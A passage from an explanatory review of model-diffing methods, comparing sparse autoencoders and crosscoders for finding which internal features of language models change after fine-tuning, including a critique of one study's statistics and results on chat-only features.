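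In a space with 3,584 dimensions, the closest match to a random direction among 16,384 features would typically have a cosine of about 0.066. The study found the same value for the median new feature, so most of the new features were no closer to the base dictionary than random directions are. Prasanth K describes 0.07 as slightly above the value of about zero expected by chance, but zero is the expected value for one random pair, not for the best of 16,384.

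Completely new features would give this result, but so would features that had barely been trained. Only about 10 to 42 of the new SAE's 16,384 features were active on an average token, so many may have stayed near their random starting values. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help show how closely features normally match, and Prasanth K lists this as a priority for future work.

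The existing SAE also reconstructed the differences with errors larger than the differences themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations can be quite unlike either. A fairer test would reconstruct the base and tuned activations separately and then subtract the results.

The fine-tuned models gave exactly the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so the study could not connect the new features to any change in behaviour.

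#### How far the findings conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one reconstructed whole activations and the other examined only the change from fine-tuning. A base SAE can reconstruct whole activations well even if it reconstructs the change poorly. For example, if fine-tuning accounts for 5% of the variance in a tuned model's activations, a base SAE that missed the change completely would lose only about 5 percentage points of explained variance.

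They do disagree about whether fine-tuning mostly reuses features or creates new ones, and a base SAE alone cannot settle this. It can reconstruct a tuned activation only from the features it already has, so anything new shows up as reconstruction error or as a misleading mixture of old features. Training an SAE on the chat model helps only partly. Galichin and colleagues found that such SAEs reconstructed chat activations about 9% better than base SAEs did, but they were also trained on chat text, which could explain much of the improvement.

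### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. For an input $x$, each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model. Minder and colleagues showed that this can be an artefact of training. The original method penalises the lengths of both directions, which can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. It can also split a shared concept into separate features, one for each model.

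To detect these errors, the researchers checked how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method found 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the check. A different method, BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch instead of penalising length, and it wrongly labelled far fewer features as chat-only. The features it found included several related to refusal, each with different triggers, and others that responded to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings.

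Minder and colleagues then passed the base model's activations from layer 13, halfway up the network, into the chat model's upper layers and measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the chat model's own. Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% near the start. There, the more chat-specific half of the selected features accounted for a 50% reduction, compared with 6% for the other half. The features affected the chat model's behaviour, but the crosscoder had missed a substantial part of the difference between the models.

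Newer versions extend the method to harder comparisons. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is designed for fine-tuning on a narrow subject. One feature it found responds to words such as "consent", "harm" and "inappropriate". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It also uses steering to check whether features that seem relevant to behaviour actually affect it.

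Crosscoders can't yet answer the question *Feature Drift* raises. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that appears only in the tuned model may be new or may be an old feature that has become active in different contexts. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation strength for both models, so it can't record that the feature was active on some prompts before fine-tuning and on others afterwards.
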